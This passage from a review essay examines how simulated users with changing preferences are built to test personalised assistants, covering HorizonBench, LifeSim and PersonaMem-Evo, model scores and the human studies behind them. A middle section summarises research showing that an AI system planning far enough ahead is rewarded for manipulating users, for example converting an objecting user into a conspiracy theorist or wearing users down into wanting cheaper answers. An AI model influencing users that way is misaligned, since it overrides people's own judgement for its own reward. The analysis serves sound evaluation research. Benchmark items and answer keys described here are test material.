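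In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much people vary in this way. They took 5,001 posts by 1,667 Reddit users, three per user from different forums, and had GPT-4o score each post for 26 characteristics, including personality, values and attitudes to risk. They report that 74% of the variation was between posts by the same person and 26% was between people.

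These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The 74% includes measurement error, probably a lot of it, because the researchers scored every post by two methods and the two scores for the same characteristic had an average correlation of only 0.06. The 26% is close to what chance would produce. If the scores had nothing to do with who wrote the posts, the variance of three-post averages would still be a third of the variance of single posts. Counting that third as a difference between people gives a share of (1/3) / (1/3 + 1), or 25%. Harry and colleagues acknowledge that their method inflates the share. When Harry and Feng (2026) corrected for this on the five main personality traits in *Personas Are Not People*, the share fell to about 1%.

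People probably differ more than the Reddit scores indicate. On the Kuaishou video platform, behaviour differed much more between users than it did over time for the same user, though the Kuaishou figures summarise many actions per person and the Reddit scores come from three posts per person. The Reddit scores may be too noisy to show who wrote what, but they do vary somewhat with the setting. With both scoring methods, posts to a forum about suicide scored higher on neuroticism than posts to a general forum, and posts about personal finance scored higher on concern with security.

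Harry and Feng also simulated the same Reddit users. With fixed personas, 91% of the variation was between people, so each simulated user behaved almost identically in every forum. Naming the forum in the prompt lowered this share to 80%. A third version picked one of six identities to suit the forum and then had the model act it out, which lowered the share to 29%. However, none of the versions predicted how a particular person's reaction to a forum would differ from the typical reaction, with average correlations all below 0.03.

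Harry and Feng prove that a fixed persona, however detailed, cannot capture such individual reactions if it contains no information about them. The proof depends mostly on that assumption, and they accept that a persona built from a person's own behaviour in several settings would violate it. A builder who has that information can store a setting with each preference ("direct at work, Socratic on holiday"), so that the simulator doesn't treat a holiday as a change of taste.

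### The rule for the next state

A life event is the easiest cause of change to simulate because it has a date. Li and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Specht and colleagues to support the view that major life events change people. They add that such research follows broad personality traits over years and does not record the everyday preferences an assistant serves. Tastes can also drift without any particular event. Yehuda Koren's 2009 method for predicting film ratings, for example, let each user's tastes change gradually.

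If life events are the only cause, the rule for the next state is:

pₜ = f(pₜ₋₁, ℓₜ, G)

Here pₜ is the user's preference state in conversation t, ℓₜ is any life event since the previous conversation, G is a record of which preferences are linked, and f is the rule that combines them. The rule may involve chance. If there has been no life event, pₜ is the same as pₜ₋₁. A builder who wants gradual drift can add a small random change every week.

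The model has to link preferences to each other because an event such as a promotion rarely changes only one. A user who starts to want direct answers will probably want shorter ones too, and may lose patience with clarifying questions. A good human assistant who noticed one of these changes would infer something about the others. If the simulator changed each preference independently, a personalised assistant could not do the same.

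This rule lets a tester find out why an assistant gave a wrong answer. If the answer would have suited the user before her promotion, the assistant probably remembered her old preference and failed to update it. If it would never have suited her, the assistant may have forgotten what she said or never understood it.

### When a preference shows

A simulator with only this rule might have its users announce each change as soon as it happened. The test would then measure little more than whether the assistant had read the latest message. Expression therefore needs its own rule:

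mₜ ~ g(pₜ, cₜ, aₜ)

The user's message mₜ depends on her preferences pₜ, her situation cₜ and the assistant's actions aₜ in that conversation. The symbol ~ means the simulator draws the message at random from the possibilities that g allows. A promotion in March can therefore change her preferences immediately but not show in her messages until May. Because the message also depends on her situation, she can ask for a short answer on a train even though she generally likes long ones.

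People are not very accurate about their own future preferences either. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), argue that people know which way their tastes will change but underestimate by how much. They write the prediction as:

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α)u(c, s) + αu(c, s′)

The term u(c, s) is how much the person will actually enjoy c in a future state s, and s′ is the state she is in now. She predicts correctly if α is 0, and assumes she will always feel as she does now if α is 1.

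Their clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which office workers chose a snack to receive a week later. Among hungry workers who expected to be hungry when the snack arrived, 78% chose an unhealthy one. Among workers who had just eaten and expected to have just eaten when it arrived, 26% did. Hungry workers choosing for a time after lunch should have chosen like the second group, but 42% chose an unhealthy snack. Workers who had just eaten and were choosing for a time when they would be hungry should have chosen like the first group, but only 56% chose an unhealthy snack. Treating these percentages as rough measures of enjoyment gives an α of (42 − 26) / (78 − 26) = 0.31 for the hungry workers and (78 − 56) / (78 − 26) = 0.42 for those who had just eaten.

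If someone had asked the future chief executive in January how she would like her questions answered after a promotion, she would probably have predicted too small a change. A simulator that based her January answer on her actual June preferences would make asking users about their future preferences seem much more useful than it is.

### Stable tastes in changing circumstances

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, propose that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes. In their account, the price of something a household wants includes the cost of the time and skill, as well as the goods, that the household uses to produce it.

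Stigler and Becker's main example is music. People who hear a lot of good music tend to want more of it, which looks like a change of taste. Stigler and Becker say that listeners build up "consumption capital", a skill in appreciating music that makes each hour of listening more rewarding. Appreciation then takes less time to produce, so people consume more of it, although they value it exactly as they did before. Similarly, they argue that advertising changes what people believe, correctly or incorrectly, a product will do for them, but does not change their tastes.

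On this view, the chief executive has always wanted good decisions and disliked wasting time, but her promotion left her less time for Socratic dialogue. A simulator built on changing tastes would switch her preference to direct answers in March and keep it there until something else changed it. If the simulator instead assumed stable tastes, it would keep her values the same all year and increase her workload from March. The simulated executive would then want direct answers whenever she was busy, go back to Socratic questions on a free Sunday, and probably return to them for good if she resigned. Any other simulated user with her workload and skills would want the same.

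Both simulators could generate identical conversations from March to June, and the clearest difference would appear only if her earlier circumstances returned. Even then the result might be inconclusive, because if she still wanted direct answers after resigning, Stigler and Becker could reply that she had become skilled at using them. They accept that nobody can prove their thesis directly, and defend it as the more productive way to do economics.

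Their claim that people have similar tastes is harder to accept in research on personalisation. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (2014), a field experiment that borrows their title and framework, found that people's preferences differed considerably at a single point in time. But a builder can use their main idea without accepting that claim. A test needs a dated record of whatever changed, and that record can describe the user's workload and beliefs instead of her tastes.

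### One promotion in three simulators

Suppose a team simulates users who like Socratic questioning in January and become chief executives in March. Each user has 12 weekly conversations after the promotion and then asks for advice in June. The assistant can answer with questions or with a direct framework.

A simulator with a fixed persona keeps the sentence about Socratic questioning in the prompt all year. The simulated user may mention her promotion and even sound more hurried, but the answer key still counts Socratic questions as correct in June. The scoring would penalise an assistant that sensibly adapted to her new job and give full marks to one that ignored everything after January.

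In the second simulator, the model freely rewrites the persona after each conversation. By June the persona might be a busy executive who enjoys thoughtful discussion but values efficiency. This description is believable, and its dated versions show roughly when it changed. But the tester can't use it to determine which answer is right, or whether the change came from the promotion, the assistant, or the model drifting as it paraphrased its own text. Running the simulation a hundred times would show how often the model makes such a change, but not why.

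The third simulator models the change in preference explicitly. In an invented example, a promotion has a 0.7 probability of switching a user's preference to direct answers, and she reveals her current preference in one conversation out of ten. The simulator records whether each user switched, so her true preference in June is known even if she never reveals it. An assistant that relies on the January preference will be correct for 30% of users, while one that assumes every promotion changes the preference will be correct for 70%.

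The team can also calculate the best possible score. The chance that a user shows her preference at least once in 12 conversations is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%. An assistant that noticed every sign, and assumed a switch when it saw none, would judge 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.7 = 92% of users correctly. The errors on the remaining 8% would be unavoidable. With the other two simulators, the team could not work out how many errors were avoidable.

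### Assistants that change their users

So far the assistant has only had to keep up with the user. It may also change her, by teaching her something, wearing down her objections or getting her used to a certain kind of answer. To allow for this, the rule needs one more term:

pₜ = f(pₜ₋₁, ℓₜ, aₜ₋₁, G)

The new term, aₜ₋₁, is what the assistant did in the previous conversation. Including it lets a tester compare assistants by what their users come to want, as well as by how well the assistants satisfy those wants.

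*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models preference change with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of situations s, a set of actions a, probabilities for what happens next, and one reward function that scores each step. The paper adds θ, the user's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects the user's judgement. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The transition function T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) gives the probability of each next situation and cognitive state together, so an action can change both the situation and how the user judges it.

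In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, showing them totals −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that plans at least three steps ahead and maximises the total will therefore convert Bob, although he objected at the start. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases with one irreversible change. If the average reward a system can get after the change is higher than the best it can get without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

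Planning less far ahead helps with Bob, but not in every case. In another of their examples, clickbait pleases a user immediately but later makes him distrust all recommendations, so only a system that plans a short way ahead would choose it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a user's judgements should count, and all eight have serious faults. Bob's case uses real-time reward, Σₜ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). The user judges each step by the preferences he has at that moment, so the system is rewarded for making him easier to please.

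A system that judges every step by the user's initial preferences, R_θ₀, can still have an incentive to influence the user. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and will convert him back if he changes his mind. Initial preferences can even be a reason to change someone. Derek dreams of becoming a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition will talk him into it and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

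The most cautious of the eight allows only policies that every version of the user would like at least as much as the system doing nothing. Among these, it picks one that cannot be improved for any version without making it worse for another. Bob's two versions disagree so completely that only doing nothing passes. A tutor or therapy chatbot held to this standard might be unable to help the people whose views most need to change.

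A test that scores answers by the user's current preferences, as in the June example, uses real-time reward. That is reasonable if only life events can change those preferences. If the assistant can change them too, it can raise its score by making the user want what it already provides.

### Influence that a test cannot detect

Carroll and colleagues measure influence by comparison with a system that does nothing. An assistant influences a user if the probabilities of her possible sequences of cognitive states differ from what they would have been without it. Suppose a simulator changes preferences only through life events, and the assistant has no effect on which events happen. Then for every assistant π and the do-nothing assistant π₀:

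Pr(p₁, …, p_T | π) = Pr(p₁, …, p_T | π₀)

The two sides are equal because the rule does not depend on anything the assistant does. The measured influence on the user's preferences is therefore zero for any assistant, including one that flatters, frightens or misleads its users. Fixed personas are the extreme case because their preferences never change.

The users with promotions show how this could mislead a team. About 30% of users keep their old preference for Socratic questioning after the promotion. Suppose preferences also have a second cause of change, and each week of direct answers converts a user who still likes Socratic questioning with a probability of 0.05. Over 12 weeks, an assistant that always answers directly would convert 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, of the users who had kept their old preference.

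| Assistant | Users who want direct answers in June, life events only | The same, with the assistant's influence added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
| Always asks Socratic questions | 70% | 70% |
| Always answers directly | 70% | 84% |

With life events only, the table shows no sign that any assistant affects its users. With influence added, the direct assistant suits 84% of users in June instead of 70%, though it has learned nothing about them. A team that looked only at satisfaction would mistake this for better personalisation. If the team compared the 84% with the 70% expected without an assistant, it could see that the extra 14 percentage points came from changing the users.

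The comparison can show whether the assistant influenced users and by how much, but someone still has to judge whether that influence was manipulative or acceptable. The users may have discovered that direct answers suit them, or the assistant may have worn them down because short answers are cheaper to produce. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe one story in which the influence seems sinister and another in which it seems welcome.

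A test with simulated users whose preferences can't change can still reveal some bad behaviour, because a reviewer can read the transcripts and notice flattery, threats or false claims. The transcripts would show what the assistant tried, but not whether it would work on anyone. Influence through 12 weeks of ordinary short answers would leave nothing suspicious in them. If a simulated user gave in during a conversation, the transcript would show it, but the simulator would still record no change of preference.

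Adding the assistant's actions to the rule solves the problem only for the kinds of influence the builder thought to include. It also requires a number for how easily users change, such as the 5% a week above. Setting it too high will make harmless assistants look manipulative, while setting it too low will hide real manipulation. Realistic values would have to come from long-term studies of real people using different assistants. Such studies would also need a sensible baseline for comparison, such as no assistant at all, a plain search engine or last year's model. Carroll and colleagues admit that this baseline is hard to define in practice. In a simulator, a team can at least run the same users through the same life events with each baseline and see how much the result depends on the choice.

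## A simulator in which life events change linked preferences

The chief executive comes from HorizonBench, a benchmark whose simulator has most of the parts that a model of preference change needs. Li and colleagues used it to generate six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users. Each user's history has about 159 conversations, and the histories average 163,000 tokens. Language models then answered 4,245 multiple-choice questions about the users' current preferences.

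### How the generator works

The generator records each user's persona, social connections, life events and preferences in a mental state graph. Each preference has attributes with named values, so a user's preference for emotional support has a "response structure" attribute whose value might be "narrative storytelling". The graph also links preferences that depend on each other. For example, a user's diet affects which restaurants they choose, and that affects their plans for going out with friends.

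Each conversation has an occasion, such as rehearsing for a debate. The occasion doesn't change any of the simulated user's preferences. Li and colleagues took the mix of occasions from research on AI companions: 26% are for emotional support, 26% for writing stories together and 22% for romantic conversation. The simulated users therefore resemble people who chat with a companion more than people who use an assistant at work.

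Life events are separate from these occasions, and each life event has a 0.15 chance of changing the user's preferences. If it does, the program selects a group of two to five linked preferences. A language model then invents one event that would plausibly change all of them, and gives each preference a new value clearly different from the old one and a reason for the change. The program saves all this in the graph. The model then writes a short conversation in which the user mentions the event but not the new preferences.

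The program also records the day on which the user last expressed each preference, and a life event doesn't reset that date. Once the user has gone 30 days without expressing a preference, the program can test whether the assistant knows it. Suppose a user shows on day 10 that she likes long explanations, and an event on day 45 makes her prefer short ones. Her last expression is already 35 days old, so the program could test the assistant on her new preference immediately, before she has shown it. In other cases, the user shows her new preference in later conversations before the test.

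Each question has five possible replies to the user's latest message. One suits the current value of the preference, and a language model writes four others to suit different values. If the preference has changed, one of the four suits the old value, and the other three suit values the user has not held. Li and colleagues treat choosing the reply that suits the old value as a sign that the assistant has failed to update its belief about the user.

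### The restaurant owner

Li and colleagues follow one simulated user, a restaurant owner, from her first preference to a test question. In September, she likes the assistant to give her emotional support by telling stories. By November, life events have changed this preference to step-by-step action plans, and the graph includes the cause.

In the test conversation, she needs encouragement before a debate about investment in her block, with developers present. The first of five replies tells her a story, which would have been the correct answer in September. The second gives her a three-step plan and is the correct answer now. The third asks her a series of questions, the fourth lists quick tips such as "look at the host, not the developers", and the fifth invites her to stop and breathe. All five are reasonable things to say to a nervous speaker, and nothing in her latest message shows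 which she would like best. Her history contains about 370,000 tokens, more than twice the average.

The question depends on her preferring one kind of structure whenever she needs support. A real restaurant owner might want a plan for a debate but a story after a bad week, and the answer key doesn't allow for that difference.

### How often preferences change

If a user goes through ten life events, an average of 1.5 of them (10 × 0.15) will change her preferences. The chance that none of them do is 0.85¹⁰, or 20%, and the chance that at least two do is 46%. If groups of two, three, four and five preferences are equally likely, ten life events will produce about five changed preferences on average.

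Li and colleagues based the 0.15 on a study of real people. Over 13 weeks, 160 participants completed seven surveys about two weeks apart, which produced 83,024 ratings. In each survey, they rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale, including how spicy they like their food and how crowded they like places to be. They also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, then listed and rated six of their preferences that it might affect. In the next survey, they reported whether the experience had happened and rated the six again.

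In 470 cases, the event had happened or was under way and the participant had given all the ratings. Li and colleagues counted an event as changing someone's preferences if between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. By this definition, 17.5% of the events changed preferences (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). The ratings that moved changed by an average of 3.64 points.

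The three-point threshold is a judgement about what counts as a large change, and the estimate depends heavily on it:

| Minimum movement | Events that changed preferences | Expected number in ten events | Chance of none in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 7.0 | Below 0.01% |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 4.6 | 0.2% |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 1.8 | 15% |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 0.7 | 51% |

With a two-point threshold, almost every simulated user would change several times in ten events. With a four-point threshold, about half would never change.

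Some of the 17.5% may not be real change. People often answer the same question differently on different days, as participants in the two-hour interview study did. Three points is a big jump, but an event counts if at least two of its six ratings move that far. If each rating had a 12.9% chance of doing so at random, independently of the others, 17.5% of events would count even if nobody's preferences had changed.

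The number of jumps per event is some evidence against this explanation. If all the jumps were independent noise, the qualifying events would average 2.2 jumps each, but they averaged 2.6, so the ratings moved together more than independent noise would make them. Real changes in linked preferences would produce this pattern, but a minority of careless participants could too.

Participants delayed or cancelled some of their planned events, and the ratings that followed could largely settle how much of the 17.5% is real change and how much is noise. If ratings changed about as often after a cancelled event as after one that happened, most of the 17.5% would be noise. Li and colleagues left the delayed and cancelled events out of the estimate and did not report a rate for them, but they have released the data, so other researchers can calculate one.

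The sample is also narrow. All but one of the participants were aged 18 to 39, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. A new experience planned for the next fortnight is usually less significant than becoming a chief executive, which would make the estimate too low for major life events. Participants also chose the six preferences because they expected the event to affect them, which would make the estimate too high for preferences in general.

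The 0.15 has a limited effect on the benchmark scores, because Li and colleagues report accuracy separately for changed and unchanged preferences, and 59% of the questions concern changed ones. The 0.15 would matter much more to a team that used the generator to estimate how often its assistant would misjudge real users.

### Results for 25 models

Li and colleagues gave the full histories to 25 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest from early 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 52.8% of answers correct. The average was 26.3%, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing.

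All 25 models did worse when the preference had changed, but the average difference was only 2.7 percentage points. When they answered these questions incorrectly, they chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies.

Both effects are small compared with the models' overall error rate. The models got about 75% of the changed-preference questions wrong and chose the outdated reply on roughly 22% of them (0.75 × 0.292). If errors had been spread evenly, they would have chosen it on 19%, so failure to update would account for only about three extra outdated answers per hundred questions. The models also got 72% of the questions about unchanged preferences wrong, so most of their errors must have some other cause.

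The excess of outdated answers also depends on which model generated the users. Outdated answers made up 38.2% of errors on histories generated by OpenAI's o3, compared with 25.7% on those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% on those from Gemini 3 Flash. The Claude and Gemini histories together supply 77% of the questions. The accuracy gap between changed and unchanged preferences varied less, from 2.5 to 2.9 points across the three generators.

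Even 25% may be too low a baseline. The old value comes from the user's own record, so it probably fits her persona, while the model that wrote the other wrong values was instructed to make them contrast as much as possible. A model without the user's history might therefore choose the old value more than a quarter of the time. Measuring how often models choose it without the history would give a better baseline.

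In another experiment, Li and colleagues rewrote the parts of the o3 conversations that show preferences. In one version, users stated their preferences outright. In the other, they gave hints, which the instructions said should be so faint that at most one or two people in ten would notice them. Average accuracy was 27.9% with the statements and 26.4% with the hints. This small difference suggests that many of the 25 models made little use of what the users said. A model can fail to update a preference only if it learned the old one, so the better models and the newer ones are more informative about this failure.

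### What the filter does to the scores

The questions are hard partly because Li and colleagues kept only those that five models all got wrong. The models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, saw some of the conversation but not the full history. Of 45,006 candidate questions, 4,245 were kept.

A filter was needed because the models could often work out the correct reply from the visible conversation, so the test would otherwise have measured this ability along with knowledge of the user. Only 9.4% of the questions were missed by all five models, compared with the roughly 33% (0.8⁵) expected if they had guessed randomly and independently.

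But the filter also pushes scores down. It removes the questions whose most natural-looking reply is correct, so a model that ignores the history and picks the most natural reply will score below chance, which is 20%. This probably explains most of the scores below chance. Eight of the ten models that scored below 20% overall also did so on unchanged preferences, where there is no outdated reply to choose. GPT-5, for example, scored 15.4% on these.

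Li and colleagues also tried a weaker filter, which kept 3,628 questions that at least three of the five models had missed. Average accuracy was 38.9%, compared with 27.0% on the 981 strictly filtered questions from o3. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 53.2% to 73.7%. The headline score of 52.8% therefore describes performance on an especially hard tenth of the candidate questions, and real users would probably be easier to please. Outdated replies still made up 54.3% of errors on changed preferences with the weaker filter.

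Four of the five filter models are also among the 25 models tested, which seems to put them at a disadvantage. They averaged 20.9% on the full benchmark, compared with 27.3% for the other 21, but they are mostly small or old models that would be expected to do worse anyway. Switching from the strict to the weaker filter raised their average by 11 points and the others' by 12, so there is no sign that the strict filter hurt them more. This can't rule out a disadvantage, because most of the filter models had also missed every question in the larger set left by the weaker filter. Leaving the four out doesn't change the main findings, since the other 21 models all did worse on changed preferences and each chose the outdated reply in more than 25% of its errors.

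### Telling two newer models about the change

The strongest evidence comes from a separate test of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4. Li and colleagues selected 200 questions about changed preferences whose histories contain both a conversation that shows the old preference and one that mentions the life event. They gave each model three versions of the history. The first was the complete history. The second contained only the relevant conversations, including any that showed the new preference. The third was the second version plus one sentence in which the user says her preference has changed and names the new value.

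| History | GPT-6 Astra: correct | GPT-6 Astra: outdated | Gemini 4: correct | Gemini 4: outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 28.5% | 29.5% | 63.5% | 19.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 38.0% | 58.0% | 23.5% |
| The same, with the change stated | 49.0% | 24.5% | 69.0% | 17.0% |

The percentages for outdated replies are shares of all answers, not of errors. Gemini 4's 63.5% is based on 200 selected questions, whereas the 25 models answered all 4,245, so it is not comparable with the 52.8% and does not set a new record.

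Removing irrelevant conversations cut the median history from 117,000 tokens to 5,300 but did not help GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4, so finding the right conversations was not their main problem. Stating the change raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4. With only the relevant conversations, more than half of each model's errors were outdated replies, compared with 29.2% for the 25 older models on the full benchmark.

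The added sentence names the correct value, so the models might have just matched the words. To test this, Li and colleagues replaced it with a sentence that conveyed the new value in different words, on the 195 questions for which they could write one. GPT-6 Astra still gained 16.9 points. Adding a sentence about clearing out an email inbox made almost no difference to its score, so for this model the improvement seems to come from the information about the change.

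The result for Gemini 4 is less clear, because the paraphrase raised its accuracy by 6.7 points and the irrelevant sentence about the inbox raised it by 4.6. Most of the gain from the paraphrase might therefore come from adding any extra sentence. On these 195 questions, stating the change outright raised its accuracy by only 5.6 points more than the irrelevant sentence did.

GPT-6 Astra also got about half the questions wrong when the user had just stated the new preference, so those errors can't come from failing to infer the change. Some of the replies may not express their intended values clearly. But when each model read one reply at a time and had to pick the value behind it, it matched the answer key about 82% of the time, so unclear replies leave many of GPT-6 Astra's errors unexplained.

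The models were less accurate when they answered from their own notes. Each model read the relevant conversations and wrote up to 400 words about the user, with instructions to record any change and its cause. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell from 27.0% to 21.5% and Gemini 4's from 58.0% to 42.0%. On the main benchmark, retrieving the most relevant or most recent messages lowered accuracy for every model. A search for the user's preferred style of support is unlikely to find a conversation that mentions only a life event. With Mem0, a memory system, accuracy was about the same as with the full history.

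*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) used HorizonBench with its own measures and got a somewhat different result. Retrieving recent messages was about as good at revising beliefs as the paper's specialised memory system (0.79 against 0.78), but worse at resolving contradictions (0.58 against 0.72).

### Whether the marked answer is the right one

It is fair to mark an assistant down for missing a change only if a sensible person could have worked out the new preference. Li and colleagues tested whether people could do this on 60 questions, with three annotators per question. The annotators saw the user's profile, the preference's old value and what the user said about the life event, then chose which of five values described the user after the event. The majority choice matched the answer key on 86.7% of all questions and on 83.3% of those where the life event was the only evidence.

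All three annotators agreed with the answer key on 42 of the questions. The 25 models averaged only 29.9% on these questions, and 29.8% of their errors were outdated replies, so debatable answers don't explain the poor results. With the full history, GPT-6 Astra scored 33.3% on these questions and Gemini 4 scored 76.2%.

The annotators had an easier task than the models because they were given the relevant conversation and told which preference to consider. They also saw the old value and were asked about the user "after the event", which hinted that something had changed. Their agreement is good evidence that the new value fits the story, but they did not have to decide whether the preference had changed.

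That decision is hard because the generator is set to leave the user's preferences unchanged after 85% of life events. An assistant that heard about a promotion and kept serving the old preference would usually be right, unless the details of the event pointed clearly to a change. In 109 of the 200 questions given to the newer models, the life event was the only evidence. GPT-6 Astra scored 20.2% on these and Gemini 4 scored 51.4%. A careful human assistant might ask the user whether she still liked stories, but the multiple-choice format doesn't allow that.

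Other benchmarks have found failures to update where the right answer is clearer. For *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) used language models to write 400 scenarios, which experts then reviewed and edited. In one, a user cycles to work but later mentions a broken leg, which rules out cycling much more clearly than a promotion rules out Socratic questioning. The user then asks for help planning the week's commute.

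The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall. When new information concerned the same fact as the old, such as where the user lives, it recognised in 92% of cases that the old belief was out of date if asked directly. It acted on the change in 71% of cases, but when the request assumed the old fact was still true, it corrected the user in only 30%. When the change affected a different fact, as the broken leg affects the commute, these figures fell to 69%, 55% and 14%. These results support using linked preferences in a simulator, because a test that changed one thing at a time would miss the harder cases.

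Chao and colleagues also found that one memory system retrieved the new information for 77.5% of the direct questions but still answered 56% of those cases incorrectly. *DynamicMem* (2026) treats forgetting a preference and failing to update it as separate problems, and *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes old memories that still affect an answer after the assistant has recognised newer ones. The problem may be fixable, since Chao and colleagues built a prototype that identifies which old memories are no longer valid whenever new information arrives. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, though they designed both the prototype and the test.

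### What the language model still decides

HorizonBench stores preferences, which surface prompting does not, and a program decides whether they change and how many change together. But a language model still chooses the new values, and it invents an event to explain the changes after the program has selected which preferences will change, whereas in life the event comes first. A promotion therefore has no set probability of making someone want direct answers, and nobody can calculate the best possible score, unlike in the invented example with the chief executives.

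If the model that generates the users associates being an executive with becoming brisk, its simulated executives will probably become brisk, whether or not real ones do. An assistant built on a similar model might then guess such changes easily. There is little sign of this so far, as Claude and OpenAI models did slightly worse on questions generated by a model from the same company than on the rest. But the filter included models from all three companies, so it would have removed many of the questions that this similarity made easy.

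HorizonBench can't detect whether an assistant changes its users' preferences, because only life events can change preferences in its simulator and the conversations are complete before the model under test reads them.

So far the generator uses the human study only to set how often preferences change and by how much. The study's data could also determine some of what the language model now decides. Participants described their events, and their ratings show which preferences changed and in which direction. A builder could use this to estimate which kinds of event tend to change which preferences, although 470 events is a small sample for that.

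## Other designs for changing preferences and how they compare with real behaviour

In HorizonBench, only a life event can change what a user prefers. Other researchers change the user's surroundings but not her tastes, plan a series of changes before writing any conversations, or update her profile in response to what she is recommended. The choice affects which weaknesses a test can reveal. For example, an assistant that always follows the latest message will cope with a user who changes her mind once, but not with one who wants short answers only at work.

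### Fixed tastes in a changing day

*LifeSim* (Duan, Huang and Wei, 2026) keeps each user's long-term preferences fixed and varies the time, place, weather and recent events. It follows the belief-desire-intention model, an account of how people decide what to do. A simulated user's beliefs are her profile and her view of the current situation. Her desires are the things she might want from an assistant, and her intention is the desire she acts on.

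Each simulated user visits the places that a real person in New York or Tokyo recorded on the app Foursquare. At each visit, there is a probability of 1/(1 + e^−ΔT) that an event prompts the user to turn to an assistant, where ΔT is the time since the last such event. If one does, a language model suggests three likely events, arising from the user's body, state of mind and surroundings. For each suggestion, the program retrieves three similar entries from a pool of about 113,000 events paired with requests. The requests come from real conversations with chatbots, but a model invented the events that might have prompted them. A model ranks the nine candidates and removes any that could not happen in that place. The program draws one with a probability proportional to e^−r, where r is its rank, and the model adapts the details to the user.

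These rules are precise but fairly arbitrary. With nine candidates, the program picks the top-ranked one 63% of the time and the second 23% of the time, even if the two were almost equally likely according to the model. Since ΔT can't be negative, the chance of an event never falls below one half, so these users would have something to ask an assistant at at least half of the places they visit.

The benchmark has 1,200 scenarios, ten for each of 120 users. In one, a man is at the gym on a rainy Monday after weighing himself and disliking the result. He asks how to burn fat. He wants something low-impact other than running, such as swimming, but he doesn't say so at first, and the assistant recommends interval training. GPT-5 recognised 79.5% of the wishes users expressed and 52.2% of those they left unspoken. DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking did best, with 80.6% and 59.3%. Three other language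 models did the scoring.

In a longer test, the user reveals a preference in the first scenario and the assistant needs it in the last. Assistants satisfied fewer unspoken wishes as the history grew. Because the preference stays the same throughout, the assistants were failing to remember or apply it, not failing to update it. LifeSim is close to Stigler and Becker's view that tastes stay the same while circumstances change. It would suit a team that wants to know whether its assistant can distinguish a change in circumstances, such as a rainy evening, from a change in taste.

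Duan and colleagues compared the timing of their simulated events with real Foursquare records and found that it matched much better than the timing of events a model invented from a profile alone. This is unsurprising because the simulated events take their times from the same dataset. The records also show only when people visit places, and they may not consult an assistant there.

The human checks were about plausibility. Two experts judged more than 95% of the users' wishes reasonable in a sample of 50 scenarios. But a scenario can be reasonable on its own and still not fit the person. GPT-4o scored the match between events and profiles at 97 out of 100 on average, yet in one published example the profile describes a woman aged 18 to 35 and the events happen to "a middle-aged man". One of his events takes place at "Subway", probably a metro station in the Foursquare data, but the model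 has him buy a sandwich there.

### Changes planned in advance

PersonaMem-Evo changes what users prefer. It extends PersonaMem-v2 and is one of the tests in *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) for assistants whose surroundings keep changing. About 85% of the eligible preferences get a plan of one to five updates. A program chooses the number of updates and the kind of change, and a language model writes each new preference from the one before it. The model then writes a conversation that hints at the new preference.

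The designers chose the proportions of each kind of change as settings for the generator, not as estimates of how people change. In 30% of plans the user replaces one thing with another, such as espresso with pour-over coffee and then matcha. In another 30% her attitude to the same thing changes. She might love intense hiking, avoid it after an injury, and take up gentle trail walks once she recovers. The other 40% add a condition, alter a detail or limit the preference to certain times. If plans of every length are equally common, the average eligible preference changes about 2.6 times (0.85 × 3). In HorizonBench, by comparison, 85% of life events change no preferences.

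Some of the planned changes add a preference without replacing the old one. In one of the researchers' examples, a user prefers red cars, then blue cars, then SUVs, but she could easily want a blue SUV. A test that treated "blue" as out of date would then penalise an assistant for remembering a preference she still has.

The benchmark has ten users and 505 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Eight models, all using the same memory system, averaged 47.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. The average fell only to 40.0% when the researchers grouped questions about related preferences into chains and required every answer in a chain to be right. But there are 313 chains, so if each question belongs to one chain, the average chain has fewer than two questions. The 40.0% average is therefore weak evidence of whether an assistant can follow a preference through five updates.

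Xu and colleagues also gave the assistants a memory that records each preference it replaces and why. Average accuracy rose by 1.7 points. In a separate breakdown by type of question, accuracy rose by 5.2 points on questions about which way a preference was moving. Without the extra memory, accuracy on these questions was 46.6%, about the same as on questions that apply a single preference to a new subject (46.2%) and far higher than on questions where two preferences conflict (29.5%). Much of the difficulty therefore probably has nothing to do with changing preferences.

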